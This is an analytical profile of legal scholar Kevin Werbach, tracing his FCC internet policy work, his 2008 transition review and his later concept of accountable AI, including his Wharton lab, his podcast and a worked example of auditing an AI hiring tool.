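# Kevin Werbach and Wharton's work on accountable AI

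## Internet policy at the FCC and the 2008 presidential transition

Kevin Werbach is an American legal scholar who studies how governments and companies deal with new technologies. He holds a named professorship at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, and chairs its Department of Legal Studies and Business Ethics. According to the school's *Kevin Werbach* page, he also directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab and hosts the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*. In July 2026 he began running Wharton's MBA programme for working executives, as the school announced in *Meet the New Vice Dean of Wharton's EMBA Program*. "Accountable AI" is his own term for AI whose makers and users have obligations to others, answer for how well they meet them, and may face consequences if they fail.

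Werbach came to AI late in his career. According to *Kevin Werbach CV* (2019), he left Harvard Law School in 1994 for a job at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), edited the technology newsletter *Release 1.0* from 1998 to 2002, and then founded the Supernova Group, a consulting and conference firm. He joined Wharton in 2004 and became a full professor in 2018. By then he had written books on blockchain and on gamification, the use of game design in business.

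The FCC regulates telephone, broadcast, cable, satellite and radio communications in the United States. Its commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on its rules. In 1994 no statute put the agency in charge of the internet, but its decisions were going to affect the internet anyway. Most people at home connected by telephone, and the FCC and state regulators controlled much of what telephone companies could charge for their lines.

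Werbach was on the FCC's staff as Counsel for New Technology Policy until 1998. He coordinated the agency's internet work, advised the chairman and commissioners, and helped draft the Clinton administration's framework for electronic commerce. His older résumé, *Kevin Werbach*, also lists building the FCC's home page and leading the effort to let the public file comments electronically.

### *Digital Tornado*

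The main product of those years was *Digital Tornado*, a working paper of some eighty pages that the FCC published on 27 March 1997. In it, Werbach set out to explain why the internet was growing so fast and what a telephone regulator should do about it. The paper carries a disclaimer that the commission and its other staff did not necessarily share his conclusions. He offered it as a basis for discussion and did not propose specific rules.

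Werbach explains the growth as a feedback loop. Extra capacity makes new services possible, the services attract users, and the users want more capacity. He compares this loop to a tornado, a metaphor he credits to Paul Saffo and Eric Schmidt, among others. Four forces drive it. Digital technology turns voice, video and data into the same kind of bits, so any network can carry all three. Talent and investment follow each other into a promising industry. Competition forces companies to keep improving. The fourth force is the combination of two rules of thumb, Moore's Law and Metcalfe's Law. Under Moore's Law, the processing power that a given sum buys doubles about every eighteen months. Under Metcalfe's Law, the value of a network rises with the square of the number of its nodes, so doubling the nodes quadruples the value. Werbach calls this growth exponential when it is quadratic, but his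 argument depends only on connections getting cheaper as they become more valuable.

Werbach thought government could break the loop by regulating heavily, which would distort the market, or by doing too little. The loop would weaken if companies closed their networks or competition among access providers failed, and states could regulate as they pleased if the federal government never set out what was off limits. He wanted policymakers to plan for growth, use market pressure instead of fighting it, and favour the whole network over any single company's part of it. That last principle could count against internet firms too. He pointed out that if the FCC made telephone companies connect them for free, ordinary telephone customers might face higher rates or worse service.

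The legal puzzle concerned how the FCC classified services. Since a proceeding called *Computer II*, the agency had divided communications into "basic" services, which transmit what the customer sends, and "enhanced" services, which also process or store information. Providers of basic services were common carriers, which had to publish their prices and could not unreasonably turn customers away. Providers of enhanced services did not have these duties, and the FCC had always classified internet access as an enhanced service.

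The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defined telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user specifies. Someone who writes an email chooses both the recipient and the contents, so a literal reading might turn every company that carries email into a telephone company. Werbach thought Congress could not have intended this, but that the FCC could not ignore the words of the statute. He also rejected the easier answer, that the agency had no power over the internet at all. He wrote that its theoretical jurisdiction was "quite expansive", since the internet ran over facilities it already regulated, which left the question of whether the agency should use that power.

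### Who should pay for a long call?

The dispute over access charges shows how he approached that question. Long-distance carriers paid local telephone companies a per-minute fee to start or finish calls on their networks. When the FCC set up these charges in 1983, it exempted enhanced service providers by treating them as ordinary customers. Internet providers therefore rented regular business lines, which generally had per-minute charges only for outgoing calls, and used them only to receive calls. Their subscribers usually dialled a local number at a flat monthly rate and paid the provider a second flat rate, often about $20, so an extra hour online cost them nothing.

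In 1987 the FCC proposed to end the exemption. The idea became notorious as the "modem tax", and the agency dropped it after fierce opposition. Ten years later the local telephone companies had a new argument, based on engineering. They typically installed one path through a switch for every four to eight lines, because voice calls last three to five minutes on average and few people talk at once. In an hour, a unit with 800 lines and 100 paths can carry 1,500 four-minute calls but only 100 sixty-minute calls. Once 100 subscribers have gone online for the evening, nobody else on that unit can make a call. The companies wanted to charge internet providers by the minute to discourage long sessions and pay for bigger switches.

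Internet providers responded with a study that an industry coalition had commissioned from the consultancy Economics and Technology, Inc. Its researchers found that congestion was local, easy to fix and mostly the result of poor planning. They also estimated that the telephone companies had earned about $1.4 billion in 1995 from households that added a line to go online, far more than the companies themselves expected the upgrades to cost. Both sides had an obvious interest in their figures, and Werbach asked for better data before anyone settled the matter.

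Werbach took seriously the telephone companies' argument that switching capacity was scarce and that, if heavy users did not pay for the extra capacity they used, everyone else would. But he pointed out that teenagers and customer-service centres also made unusual demands on the network, and nobody proposed a special tariff for them. He also argued that costs depended on use at the busiest times, so a charge on every minute would be badly targeted. One alternative was to charge only the few people who stayed connected for more than, say, 200 hours a month. Existing access charges were also well above the cost of the service, and he thought it made no sense to extend a bad price to new customers in the name of efficiency.

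Werbach's most important objection concerned incentives. Everyone agreed that the lasting remedy was to take data off the voice network, preferably before it reached the first switch. Werbach was unsure whether revenue from per-minute charges would pay for that or reward the telephone companies for enlarging the old network. He did not rule out usage charges, but suggested that if the FCC allowed new ones, it could tie them to a commitment to build data networks by a set date.

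In May 1997 the FCC kept the exemption, as it had already proposed. Households later moved to digital subscriber lines and cable modems, two of the technologies Werbach had listed as ways to bypass the switch. The move ended the congestion more thoroughly than a tariff could have, but it doesn't prove that a modest charge would have done the damage internet companies feared.

Werbach reasoned about internet telephony in much the same way. In March 1996 a trade association of small and medium-sized long-distance carriers asked the FCC to regulate companies whose software let people talk over the internet. The association's members paid roughly six cents a minute in access charges, and the software companies paid none. Werbach granted that poor sound quality was no reason to exempt these companies, since the FCC regulated mobile phones, which sounded worse than landlines. But he argued that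 companies selling software don't carry calls, just as fax machine makers don't, and that internet providers could not realistically separate voice packets from other traffic. If the carriers' access charges were too high, he thought the FCC should lower them. He also wanted the FCC to consider preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because fifty different sets of state rules could deter a young industry.

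From cases like these, he concluded that regulators should begin with the "easy cases", the services that plainly need no regulation, and say so publicly to give companies some certainty while officials work on the hard ones. After that, they should prefer blunt, simple rules to elegant ones. Where an old service carries burdens that a new competitor escapes, he advised lightening those burdens, provided there is enough competition to keep the incumbents in check. He ended by saying that "the endless spiral of connectivity is more powerful than any government edict."

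The line is more libertarian than the paper. Werbach acknowledged that dial-up access was cheap partly because state regulators required flat-rate local calls and the FCC exempted internet providers from access charges. He also supported the rules that made local telephone companies open their networks to competitors, but he opposed extending telephone regulation to the services that ran over those networks.

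### The review of the FCC

Eleven years later, Werbach worked on FCC matters again, this time from outside the agency. On 14 November 2008, the Obama-Biden Transition Team (2008) named people who would lead reviews of federal agencies before the new president took office. It chose Werbach and Susan Crawford, a professor of internet law at the University of Michigan, to lead the FCC review.

Two days earlier, the Obama-Biden Transition Team had said that agency review teams would give the president-elect and his advisers the information they needed to decide on policy, budgets and personnel, and would prepare senior appointees for confirmation and their first weeks in office. Such a team cannot issue a rule or bind the commissioners. MediaPost's *Obama Picks Two To Review FCC Plans* (2008) made clear that this one could not pick the next chairman either. Crawford and Werbach reported to Tom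 Wheeler, a venture capitalist who had led the main cable and wireless trade associations. Nextgov's *Key tech players aid Obama transition behind the scenes* (2008) quoted an industry source who expected people above them to make the important choices.

The public record of their work is thin. Reviewers had to sign an ethics pledge before they approached agency officials, according to the Obama Transition Agency Review Working Group's *Information on Transition Agency Review Process* (2008). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for open access to the internet, wrote at the time that the review teams were asking current FCC officials about their plans and hearing from outside groups. Telephone companies and others were preparing letters with requests. Werbach later summarized his work as assessing the agency's main substantive and procedural problems, drawing up options for the new administration,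 and taking part in discussions of technology policy and appointments. He names no particular recommendation, so nobody can trace one to a later decision.

Reactions to the appointment depended on what people wanted from the FCC. The technology investor Joichi Ito was delighted, writing in *Susan Crawford and Kevin Werbach to lead Obama's FCC transition team* (2008), "Maybe we'll save the Internet after all." The trade press took the choice of two academics as a sign that Obama meant to keep Washington insiders at a distance, though Nextgov found many communications executives elsewhere in the transition. Crawford and Werbach had ties of their own, as both sat on Public Knowledge's advisory board. The libertarian magazine Reason was wary, noting in *Obama FCC Watch* (2008) that both wanted the law to enforce network neutrality, the principle that companies selling internet access should not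 block or favour particular traffic.

Werbach's views had changed less since 1997 than it might seem. *Digital Tornado* already listed closed networks and weak competition in internet access among the dangers. In the dial-up years, some 3,000 companies sold internet access in the United States, and a dissatisfied customer could switch providers by dialing a different number. By 2008, most homes bought broadband from the local telephone or cable company. A neutrality rule applied to the company that owned the line, and Werbach had accepted regulation of line owners all along.

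The review ended in January 2009, and others made the decisions that followed. Julius Genachowski, who had helped lead a separate transition group on technology policy, became FCC chairman that year. Blair Levin, from the same group, returned to the agency and oversaw its National Broadband Plan to extend fast internet access, then left in 2010. The commission adopted network neutrality rules in December 2010, lost most of them in court in January 2014, and passed stronger ones in 2015 under Wheeler, by then its chairman. During these years Werbach, as a professor, argued for neutrality rules in the press.

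Werbach held two part-time government jobs after the transition. In 2009 he advised the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, on a broadband grant programme in the economic stimulus package. In 2009 and 2010 he also advised the FCC, analysing law and policy for its broadband and internet projects. Neither job was a standing role in internet policy like the one he had held in the 1990s.

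### Starting early

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, in about early 2025, Werbach said he tries to take up an important technology early enough to identify the problems and help shape regulation "before it was too late". He had done so with the internet, broadband, gamification and blockchain. He put AI "in a similar bucket" because it had great promise and generated much excitement, but there was little agreement about its effects. He thinks work on ethics and regulation matters most during that period of uncertainty.

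Werbach remembered the early internet as slightly smaller than it was. He recalled fewer than 50 million users worldwide, the vast majority of them dialling in to America Online. In 1997, however, he had cited a survey that found 47 million users in the United States alone, and he had put America Online's subscribers at eight million. Still, only about 15 per cent of Americans were online, and perhaps 60,000 people a week used internet telephony when he was writing about it.

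In *Digital Tornado*, Werbach told policymakers not to wait before thinking through what the internet might do. But he did not, at that time, favor regulating early. In a footnote on the same page, he warned them against taking concrete action on "mere speculation about the potential impact of a service".

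## How Werbach came to define accountable AI, 2016 to early 2024

In 2016 Werbach created a Wharton course called "Big Data, Big Responsibilities: The Law and Ethics of Business Analytics". In early 2025 he recalled in The Philadelphia Citizen's *Is There Such A Thing As Accountable AI?* that companies were already adopting AI quickly at the time, but mostly to run their own operations. He thought business students needed to understand the legal and ethical problems that came with AI. According to Practice Source's *Wharton professor Kevin Werbach wins Aspen Institute award for legal studies course*, he believed no other business school in the country had a course like it.

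The syllabus for autumn 2020, which Werbach (2020) titled *Big Data, Big Responsibilities*, covers fourteen sessions. The early ones deal with how algorithms go wrong and how hard it is to see why. Later ones take up liability, discrimination, privacy, manipulation and monopoly. Werbach taught much of this through real cases. Students read about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a face recognition system misidentified him. They also read the preliminary accident report on Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car, and had to say who, if anyone, was responsible. A companion reading explained "moral crumple zones", the idea that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human.

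The course's last stated objective was that after graduation students "don't destroy the world, crash the economy, or go to jail". The final project, worth 40 per cent of the grade, was an audit. Each student picked a company, identified problems with its use of data or algorithms, and recommended changes, which had to include a technical fix, a legal requirement and a change in how the company worked.

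The course's name has since changed twice. Werbach's CV (2026) gives the subtitle as "Toward Accountable Artificial Intelligence", and by autumn 2026 the title was "Accountable AI". Its focus has also narrowed. In 2020 Werbach opened by asking how data science might change relations among firms, customers, employees and governments, and closed by asking how firms could best respond. The 2026 description, which the Wharton School publishes, covers how AI systems fail and who answers for it, and adds a new question about what evidence they need in order to answer. The whole course is now organised around liability, which had a single session in 2020.

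### What the 1997 view had missed

In November 2017 Werbach held a conference at Wharton to mark twenty years since his *Digital Tornado* paper. The conference papers became a book, *After the Digital Tornado* (2020), and he used the introduction to reassess his forecast. The internet had spread as he expected. But Werbach admits in *An Endless Spiral of Connectivity?* that people who thought as he did in the 1990s wrongly assumed networks would generally spread power. Instead, a few platforms became, by some measures, more powerful than the companies they displaced. The internet also made it much easier to invade people's privacy and manipulate them.

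He also went back to the paper's last line, where he had declared connectivity stronger than any government edict. He now pointed out that some of the edicts the internet overran had protected privacy and consumers or prevented harassment. In 2019 he wrote that some growth that feeds on itself is "cancerous", though in 1997 he had described such growth as something for policymakers to protect.

Werbach stopped short of recanting. He still thought that both the people who praised the internet's benefits and those who had warned about light regulation had a point, and he noted that nobody can know what stricter rules in the 1990s would have produced. He was blunter in the Philadelphia Citizen interview. He said nobody could have expected regulators to see in 2005 what Facebook would become, but later, as it was becoming evident, "we didn't move fast enough".

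Algorithms worried Werbach because they changed what networks were used for. In 1997 the internet mostly carried information between people. By 2017 companies were feeding the data they collected into software that made decisions about people, often based on obscure factors. Such software finds correlations without identifying causes. A bank's system might turn down a loan applicant because she resembles people who defaulted, and nobody at the bank may be able to tell her which resemblance mattered. Werbach thought this put ordinary ideas of legal and ethical responsibility in doubt.

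In the book, Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz and Nitin Kohli argued that people affected by an algorithm should be able to question and challenge its decisions, and that transparency alone isn't enough. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger wanted dominant platforms to share data with competitors, because having more data lets them build better machine learning models, which entrenches their lead. Werbach's chapter was about blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records that nobody can alter. He argued that a system that can't reverse transactions will eventually produce a catastrophe unless people have some way to intervene, even an imperfect one.

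### China's Social Credit System as a prototype

Werbach's next long work on algorithms was a study of China's Social Credit System, a state programme that uses databases, blacklists and software to get people and companies to obey the law and follow social values. He first posted it online in May 2020 as *Orwell That Ends Well* (Werbach, 2020). He also circulated it as *Panopticon Reborn*, after the prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. The University of Illinois Law Review published the final version in 2022.

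Werbach begins by observing that Western scholars, officials and executives disagree fiercely about what a digital society should look like but agree that it shouldn't look like China's, which they regard as an Orwellian scheme to crush dissent. He calls this picture "if not wholly incorrect, decidedly incomplete". He proposes to see the system as algorithmic regulation, which uses data collection, software and automated consequences to secure compliance with rules, and he considers it the world's most advanced prototype of such regulation.

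In the published article, *Orwell that Ends Well?*, Werbach divides the system into three components. The government treats data as infrastructure, which it builds once for many agencies to use. Feedback mechanisms then use the data to change behaviour. An oversight regime of guiding principles and legal restraints is supposed to prevent abuse. For example, if a food company breaks a safety rule, one agency records the violation, the company goes on a blacklist, and other agencies that can see the list add their own penalties. The oversight regime would govern who may blacklist the company and what penalties agencies may impose.

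Westerners usually leave that last component out, and Werbach's case for studying China depends on it. He thought the Chinese government was trying to restrain algorithmic control as well as expand it. Democracies also face powerful platforms, relentless data collection and automated decisions, so he thinks they can learn from the merits and flaws of the Chinese attempt. In his autumn 2020 course, students read about China's system alongside an article on the secret scores that American companies give their customers, which may affect how long a caller waits on hold. The students had to say how the two differed.

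Werbach grants that the Orwellian picture of the system is partly right. He calls the system imperfect, "sometimes intentionally so", which implies that some of its flaws suit the government. He leaves open whether it is the West's future or a cautionary tale.

Other scholars had also objected to the popular picture. In *The Chinese Social Credit System*, Mac Síthigh and Siems treat social credit as one example of a wider habit of rating people, along with credit scores and the ratings on eBay and Uber. Even they thought in 2019 that every Chinese citizen might eventually get a score, but that did not happen. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that officials never planned an all-encompassing score and concentrated on files that record whether people and companies obey the law. Local experiments with points ended or became voluntary.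 Daum, writing for the European University Institute, describes a system with three parts: financial credit reports, blacklists and joint punishments, and moral education. He argues that the criteria Western critics use neither come from Chinese law nor match how it works in practice.

These findings support Werbach's claim that the West misunderstood the system, but they weaken his claim that it is an advanced form of algorithmic regulation. According to the introduction to *Automating Governance in China*, some of its functions rely on officials collecting and entering data in the traditional way. MERICS adds that agencies still struggle to share their data. A blacklist that a clerk maintains by hand is an old tool of government, even if more offices can now read it. Werbach's phrase "most advanced prototype" therefore describes the plan better than the daily practice. *Algorithmic regulation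 at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) still calls the system a prominent and controversial example of algorithmic regulation, however.

Fairfield (2019), in *Data Diets and Democracy*, objects that the system "trends against democracy", for a reason that applies beyond China. Capitalist economies have long benefited from leaving information scattered among many people, and he thinks machine learning may give the advantage to whoever gathers it in one place. If he is right, a democracy that borrows the data infrastructure takes on part of the danger, whatever legal restraints it adds. Those restraints also work only if someone can enforce them against the officials who run the system, which is hard to arrange in a one-party state.

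### The definition

Werbach defined his own term, accountable AI, in an undated essay for his newsletter, *What is Accountable AI?* He mentions a federal settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that became public in December 2023, and the essay probably came before "Elements of Accountable AI", which he posted in *The Road to Accountable AI* on 5 February 2024. He therefore probably wrote it around the turn of the year, a little over twelve months after the release of ChatGPT.

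The idea came from a required MBA course on responsibility in business that Werbach teaches. On the first day, he asks students what "responsibility" means, and he writes that the discussion always ends up at accountability. He defines accountability as the feeling, and the reality, that you have obligations to others, that someone can evaluate how well you meet them, and that failing to meet them may have consequences.

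Werbach argues that without accountability, responsibility can become either principles with no force or compliance too rigid for real situations. A company can promise fairness and never find out whether its hiring software is fair. It can also follow every rule on a list and still cause a harm that the rule-writers did not foresee. He had doubts about principles before he wrote the essay. In 2020 he had his students read a comparison of the many published frameworks for AI ethics and asked whether it made them feel better or worse about the prospects for solutions.

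Werbach also liked the word "accountable" because it contains the idea of counting, which suggests measurement and management. He thought "ethical" was a less useful label because nobody is against being ethical and a company can't tell from the word what to do next.

The field already had many names. Academics had named their two main conferences with lists of terms such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Practitioners, Werbach writes, had split into "two tribes". One worked on existing problems and called its work responsible AI or AI governance, and the other worked on AI safety because it feared what more advanced systems might do. The European Union preferred "trustworthy AI". Werbach found value in all of these terms and did not expect any of them to become the standard. He wanted accountability to be the guiding idea because he thought the field had matured to the point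 where people broadly knew what they wanted from AI, and the pressing question for companies was how to get it.

### Rite Aid

Werbach's main example is Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to catch shoplifters and had done it badly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, banned the company from using the technology for five years and ordered it to destroy data. Werbach uses the case to answer people who call AI in the United States a "wild west". Congress had passed no general law on AI, but the FTC could act because older consumer protection laws still applied.

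The case fits his definition well. Rite Aid had an obligation to its shoppers, who had not agreed to be treated as suspects if they were misidentified. The FTC provided the evaluation, alleging that the system had wrongly flagged customers and that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. The consequences were the ban and the loss of the data.

The Rite Aid case also shows why Werbach wanted something between principles and compliance. A promise to respect customers would not have set a limit on false matches, and Rite Aid could have satisfied a simple rule, such as a requirement to post a notice at the door, without making its facial recognition system any more accurate. To be accountable in Werbach's sense, the company itself would have had to measure the system's errors before its staff confronted anyone, and give someone the authority to switch it off. Instead, a regulator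 evaluated the system after its mistakes had already harmed shoppers.

### Accountable to whom?

Werbach concedes that a company can call itself accountable with no real commitment, just as it can call itself ethical or responsible, and many have. But he argues that the word "accountable" at least directs attention to constraints, trade-offs and assessments, which a company can turn into action. That is a reason to prefer the word, but it leaves open who would catch a company that makes the claim without the commitment.

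Werbach says accountability can come from a supervisor, a professional norm, a contract, a court, or even the "little voice in your head". He repeated the last of these in 2025, when he said that consequences need not mean punishment. But if a guilty conscience is enough, a company whose managers feel bad about a faulty system and keep selling it would count as accountable. One reader argued similarly in a comment under the essay that people can be responsible to their own moral code, but accountability requires others. Werbach's definition starts from obligations to others, so the reader's view fits it better than the inner voice does.

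He also calls a corporation "a structure of accountability". That is true of managers, who answer to a board and to shareholders. But the shopper whom Rite Aid's cameras misidentified was neither a board member nor a shareholder, so this structure did not make managers accountable to that shopper.

The standard is just as open. Werbach says accountability leaves room for people to argue about goals and for obligations to change over time. This makes the idea flexible, but it also lets a company choose a standard it will meet. A year after the essay, executives were telling him they did not know what other companies were doing or what the best practices were. In his 2025 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said his new lab would first study what organisations do, rather than start by telling them the best practices, because AI systems and the companies using them differ too much.

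Werbach has two replies to the worry about enforcement. In the essay he asks for legislation designed for AI, but calls it only one piece of the solution, since many companies adopt serious safeguards that no law requires. He also appeals to self-interest, telling the Philadelphia Citizen that no company wants to admit after a disaster that it never did what it could have done to prevent one. This argument is persuasive for failures that become public, but weaker for those that stay hidden. A shopper whom a guard follows around a store may never learn that software picked her out, so someone outside the company has to be able to check for such harms.

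### Were the problems mapped?

Werbach was confident that companies could move on to the "how" because, he wrote, AI's problems were "fairly well mapped out" and tools existed to address most of them, although large research questions remained.

Werbach himself soon contradicted the second half of the claim. In early 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that everyone knew about privacy, bias, intellectual property and manipulation, "and yet we don't have good solutions". He told the Philadelphia Citizen much the same, and called the solutions a moving target because the technology keeps changing.

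Nearly every topic in the 2020 syllabus still matters to a bank or an employer that uses software to sort and score people. The syllabus is less complete for newer systems. By 2025 Werbach was citing companion chatbots whose users become addicted and kill themselves, a harm that the 2020 sessions on manipulation and liability address only indirectly. The essay had also left fears about more advanced AI to the safety "tribe", but by October 2026, according to the Wharton School, Werbach himself was explaining why government regulation may be necessary to keep frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in check.

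## The podcast, the Wharton lab and advice to companies, 2024 to 2026

Werbach released the first episode of *The Road to Accountable AI* on 18 April 2024. When he began studying the ethics of algorithms, almost everyone in the field was a researcher or a policy specialist, and he found it much easier to find examples of AI going wrong than of anyone getting it right. By 2024 a growing number of large companies employed people to manage the risks of AI. Werbach thought consultants' reports and statements of principle gave a poor idea of what these people did, so he decided to interview them.

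Each episode is a conversation with an expert and usually lasts about 35 minutes. By early June 2026 Werbach had published 70 episodes. Many guests run AI governance at large companies such as Walmart, Sony and Mastercard or have founded startups that sell testing and monitoring software. Others come from government and policy. In 2024 Werbach interviewed Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. A year later he spoke with Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

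### What the guests disagree about

Most guests talk about their own employer or product, and nobody is there to contradict them except Werbach. The disagreements appear across episodes.

Ravit Dotan, who runs the consulting firm TechBetter, thinks companies often know what they should do but can't get it done. In Werbach's summary of their 2025 conversation, Dotan says companies have pushed AI ethics into separate teams with little power or money, while engineers have reasons to keep their worries to themselves. Trey Causey, formerly head of responsible AI at the job site Indeed, also described a conflict with business goals but put some of the blame on the ethics teams. Causey said they had accepted a mandate too broad to fulfil and needed more technical skill to win engineers' respect. Richa Kaul, whose company Complyance sells compliance software, similarly said in April 2026 that many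 governance committees don't know enough to ask a vendor where customer data goes or whether the vendor will use it to train other clients' models.

A company has to know which diagnosis is right before it can fix the problem. Dotan's suggests giving the ethics team more power over products, but if Causey and Kaul are right, that power might go to people who can't yet tell which products are dangerous.

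Walter Haydock, founder of the risk management firm StackAware, wants companies to estimate in dollars what an AI failure would cost them, instead of doing "math with colors", such as rating a risk red or amber. He recommends ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. He thinks insurers will eventually use machine-readable audit data to price AI risks. But Werbach reports that Haydock concedes people still do about 90 per cent of the work of an AI audit by hand. A week after Haydock's episode, Phil Dawson of the AI insurer Armilla AI said that insurers also have no history of claims to learn from, so they rely on indirect signs of risk. For now, a dollar estimate of an AI failure is therefore still mostly a judgement.

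### The lab

Werbach's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, part of the larger Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, opened in January 2025. In the initiative's launch announcement for the lab, he said the path to accountable AI was "now well-marked", but within weeks he told interviewers that most companies were struggling to find it.

The Wharton Accountable AI Lab has three research areas. Its work on AI governance covers the standards, audits and codes of conduct that organisations use. Its work on regulation follows laws and court decisions around the world. Its work on ethics includes who should bear responsibility for what an AI system does, whether such a system could count as a person, and how AI affects meaningful work.

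The Wharton Accountable AI Lab has a small staff. Werbach's co-lead is Rory Van Loo, a legal scholar who came from Boston University and earlier served on the team that built the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bhargavi Ganesh is the postdoctoral researcher. Its two fellows are Jon Iwry, who writes many of the lab's notes on current events, and Radha Iyengar Plumb, who now works at IBM. Plumb previously led the Pentagon's adoption of AI, according to an earlier biography from the lab. Seven professors from Wharton and the rest of the university are affiliated with the lab, including Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist who works on auditing algorithms.

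The lab held a workshop at Penn in April 2025 and an event with Peking University in May. It has since started the *Wharton Accountable AI Forum*, which publishes short essays that explain current and forthcoming academic research to policymakers, executives and the public.

The lab's largest event so far was a research conference on 6 February 2026. Werbach and Van Loo chose 24 presenters from more than 160 submissions, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Wharton Accountable AI Research Conference Asks Who Should Govern AI*. The Initiative used generative AI to help write that report, which its staff then reviewed. The agenda, the Wharton Accountable AI Lab's *Accountable AI Research Conference* (2026), confirms the speakers and the number of talks but not what anyone said.

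One morning panel debated where regulation belongs. Werbach moderated the other, on industry practice, with Plumb, Sarah Bird of Microsoft and Heather Domin of the technology services company HCLTech. All three thought the field was still at an early stage and that companies were investing in responsible AI because customers demanded it, not only because of regulation. Bird recalled that after ChatGPT came out, boards that had paid little attention to AI ethics began asking for two-hour briefings before a project could start. Domin said clients' requirements had stayed strong whatever happened to regulation in the United States.

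These observations come from people whose employers sell AI products and services, and they are well placed to know what their customers ask for. But a bank that questions Microsoft before buying an AI system is protecting itself. The people whose loan applications the bank will assess with the system are not Microsoft's customers, and the bank may not ask the questions they would have asked.

Bird also said that companies' review processes may miss AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Anyone at Microsoft can now build one in minutes, including staff who have never written software, but companies designed their reviews for engineering teams that release products occasionally. Kaul advised mapping every action an agent can take and requiring a person to approve the critical ones, which is possible only if someone knows the agent exists.

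### Six steps and a hiring tool

In September 2025 Werbach contributed a six-step playbook for executives, *Operationalize AI Accountability*, to Knowledge at Wharton. It belongs to a series of tools that readers should be able to learn in under fifteen minutes, so it leaves out most of the detail. To see what the steps would involve, suppose a logistics company receives 6,000 applications a year for supervisor jobs and buys a tool that uses a large language model to read and rank them.

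The company first defines what the tool is for and what it must not be used for. The tool may rank applications for a recruiter to read, but it may not reject anyone on its own or guess an applicant's age or health. The company then sets up a governance board with people from legal, risk, ethics, operations and data science. Because hiring affects people's livelihoods, the board reviews the purchase before anyone signs a contract, and can ask the vendor Kaul's questions.

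Next, the company names a person or team to answer for the tool's behaviour. Werbach wants them to have legal, ethical and operational authority. This might be the head of recruitment, who must be able to switch the tool off in the middle of a hiring season, even if managers complain about empty posts. This step partly answers Dotan's objection about teams without power.

The fourth step is to make sure someone can explain the tool's decisions to people who aren't experts. The fifth is to test for bias and harm. Suppose 4,000 of the applicants are men and 2,000 are women, and the tool ranks 1,200 of the men and 400 of the women high enough to get an interview. That is 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. To look for the cause, the company could take applications with a gap in employment, remove only the gap, and run them through the tool again. If they rank much higher, the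 gap was keeping applicants from getting interviews, and women may have more such gaps because they more often take time off to raise children.

The company still has to decide whether the gap should count. Derek Leben, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon, told Werbach that firms should reject features that are irrelevant to a job even when they predict performance. Causey's experience at Indeed suggests that the company should settle such questions with its lawyers and product staff before anyone starts the analysis, or it will be tempted to choose a definition of fairness that its tool already meets. Comparing men and women would also miss some distortions. At the February conference, Jiannan Xu of the University of Maryland presented evidence on one of these, "self-preferencing" in hiring, where a model favours text that a model wrote.

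Finally, the company records how it tested and used the tool, tells employees and others the main points, and keeps checking the tool. The vendor may replace the underlying model, and the old test results would then be weak evidence of how the new one performs.

### Reasonable care

These records would also help the company if a rejected applicant sued. Many negligence cases depend on whether someone took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person would have taken in the same situation. In *From Oversight to Advantage*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative drew on a conversation with Werbach to tell executives that courts and regulators are starting to apply this standard to AI. A company has to show that it understood the risks, used known best practices and made decisions that suited the circumstances, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

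The Initiative recommends that companies start by listing every AI system in use, including those that employees have adopted without permission. The logistics company might discover that its recruiters have been pasting applications into a public chatbot for a year. Companies can then use ISO 42001 or the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

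A standard of reasonable care suits a technology that changes quickly, because a court can expect more as companies learn more. But to apply the standard, the court has to know what sensible companies do. Werbach had thought AI too varied for his lab to prescribe best practices, and a judge comparing the logistics company with its careful competitors would have the same problem.

Taking care is also not always a defence. The Initiative tells executives that the standard lets them design AI to suit their own goals "while still being protected", which overstates the protection in hiring. Under the US Civil Rights Act, an employer may be liable for a selection method that screens out far more women than men, however carefully it chose the method, unless it can show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. Testing would help the employer find and fix the problem but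 would not excuse the result.

### Can anyone explain the ranking?

Werbach's fourth step ends with the rule "If a decision can't be explained, it can't be trusted." He asks companies to be able to say what a model does, what data it learned from and why it made a specific decision.

The logistics company can say what its tool does, but probably not what data went into the underlying model, because developers rarely disclose that in full. It also can't say with confidence why the tool ranked one applicant above another. A recruiter who asks the model to explain the ranking will get a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what produced the ranking. In early 2025 Werbach told Knowledge at Wharton that explaining generative AI was an area of "advanced research", and a year later Iwry gave a talk called "The AI Explainability Gap" at the lab's conference.

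Banks have the same problem. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, point out that a bank's credit scorecard used to be a short, fixed list of factors that a supervisor could read and question. Banks now rent AI models that are probabilistic and keep changing. An opinion article in American Banker argues that US regulators were right to drop guidance designed for older statistical models, but that they left open what should replace it for large language models.

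Taken literally, Werbach's rule would keep large language models from ranking job applicants. He doesn't draw that conclusion in the playbook, and a company can come closer to following the rule by using the model for less of the decision. The model could pull facts from each application, such as years of experience and licences held, and a written formula could rank the applicants. The company could then tell an applicant that she ranked low because she had two years of experience and the job required five. If the model misread her application, she could point out the mistake.

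This approach loses some of the model's appeal, since a formula can't account for an unusual career the way a good reader can. It also doesn't guarantee fairness, because an easily explained formula could still deduct points for every year out of work.

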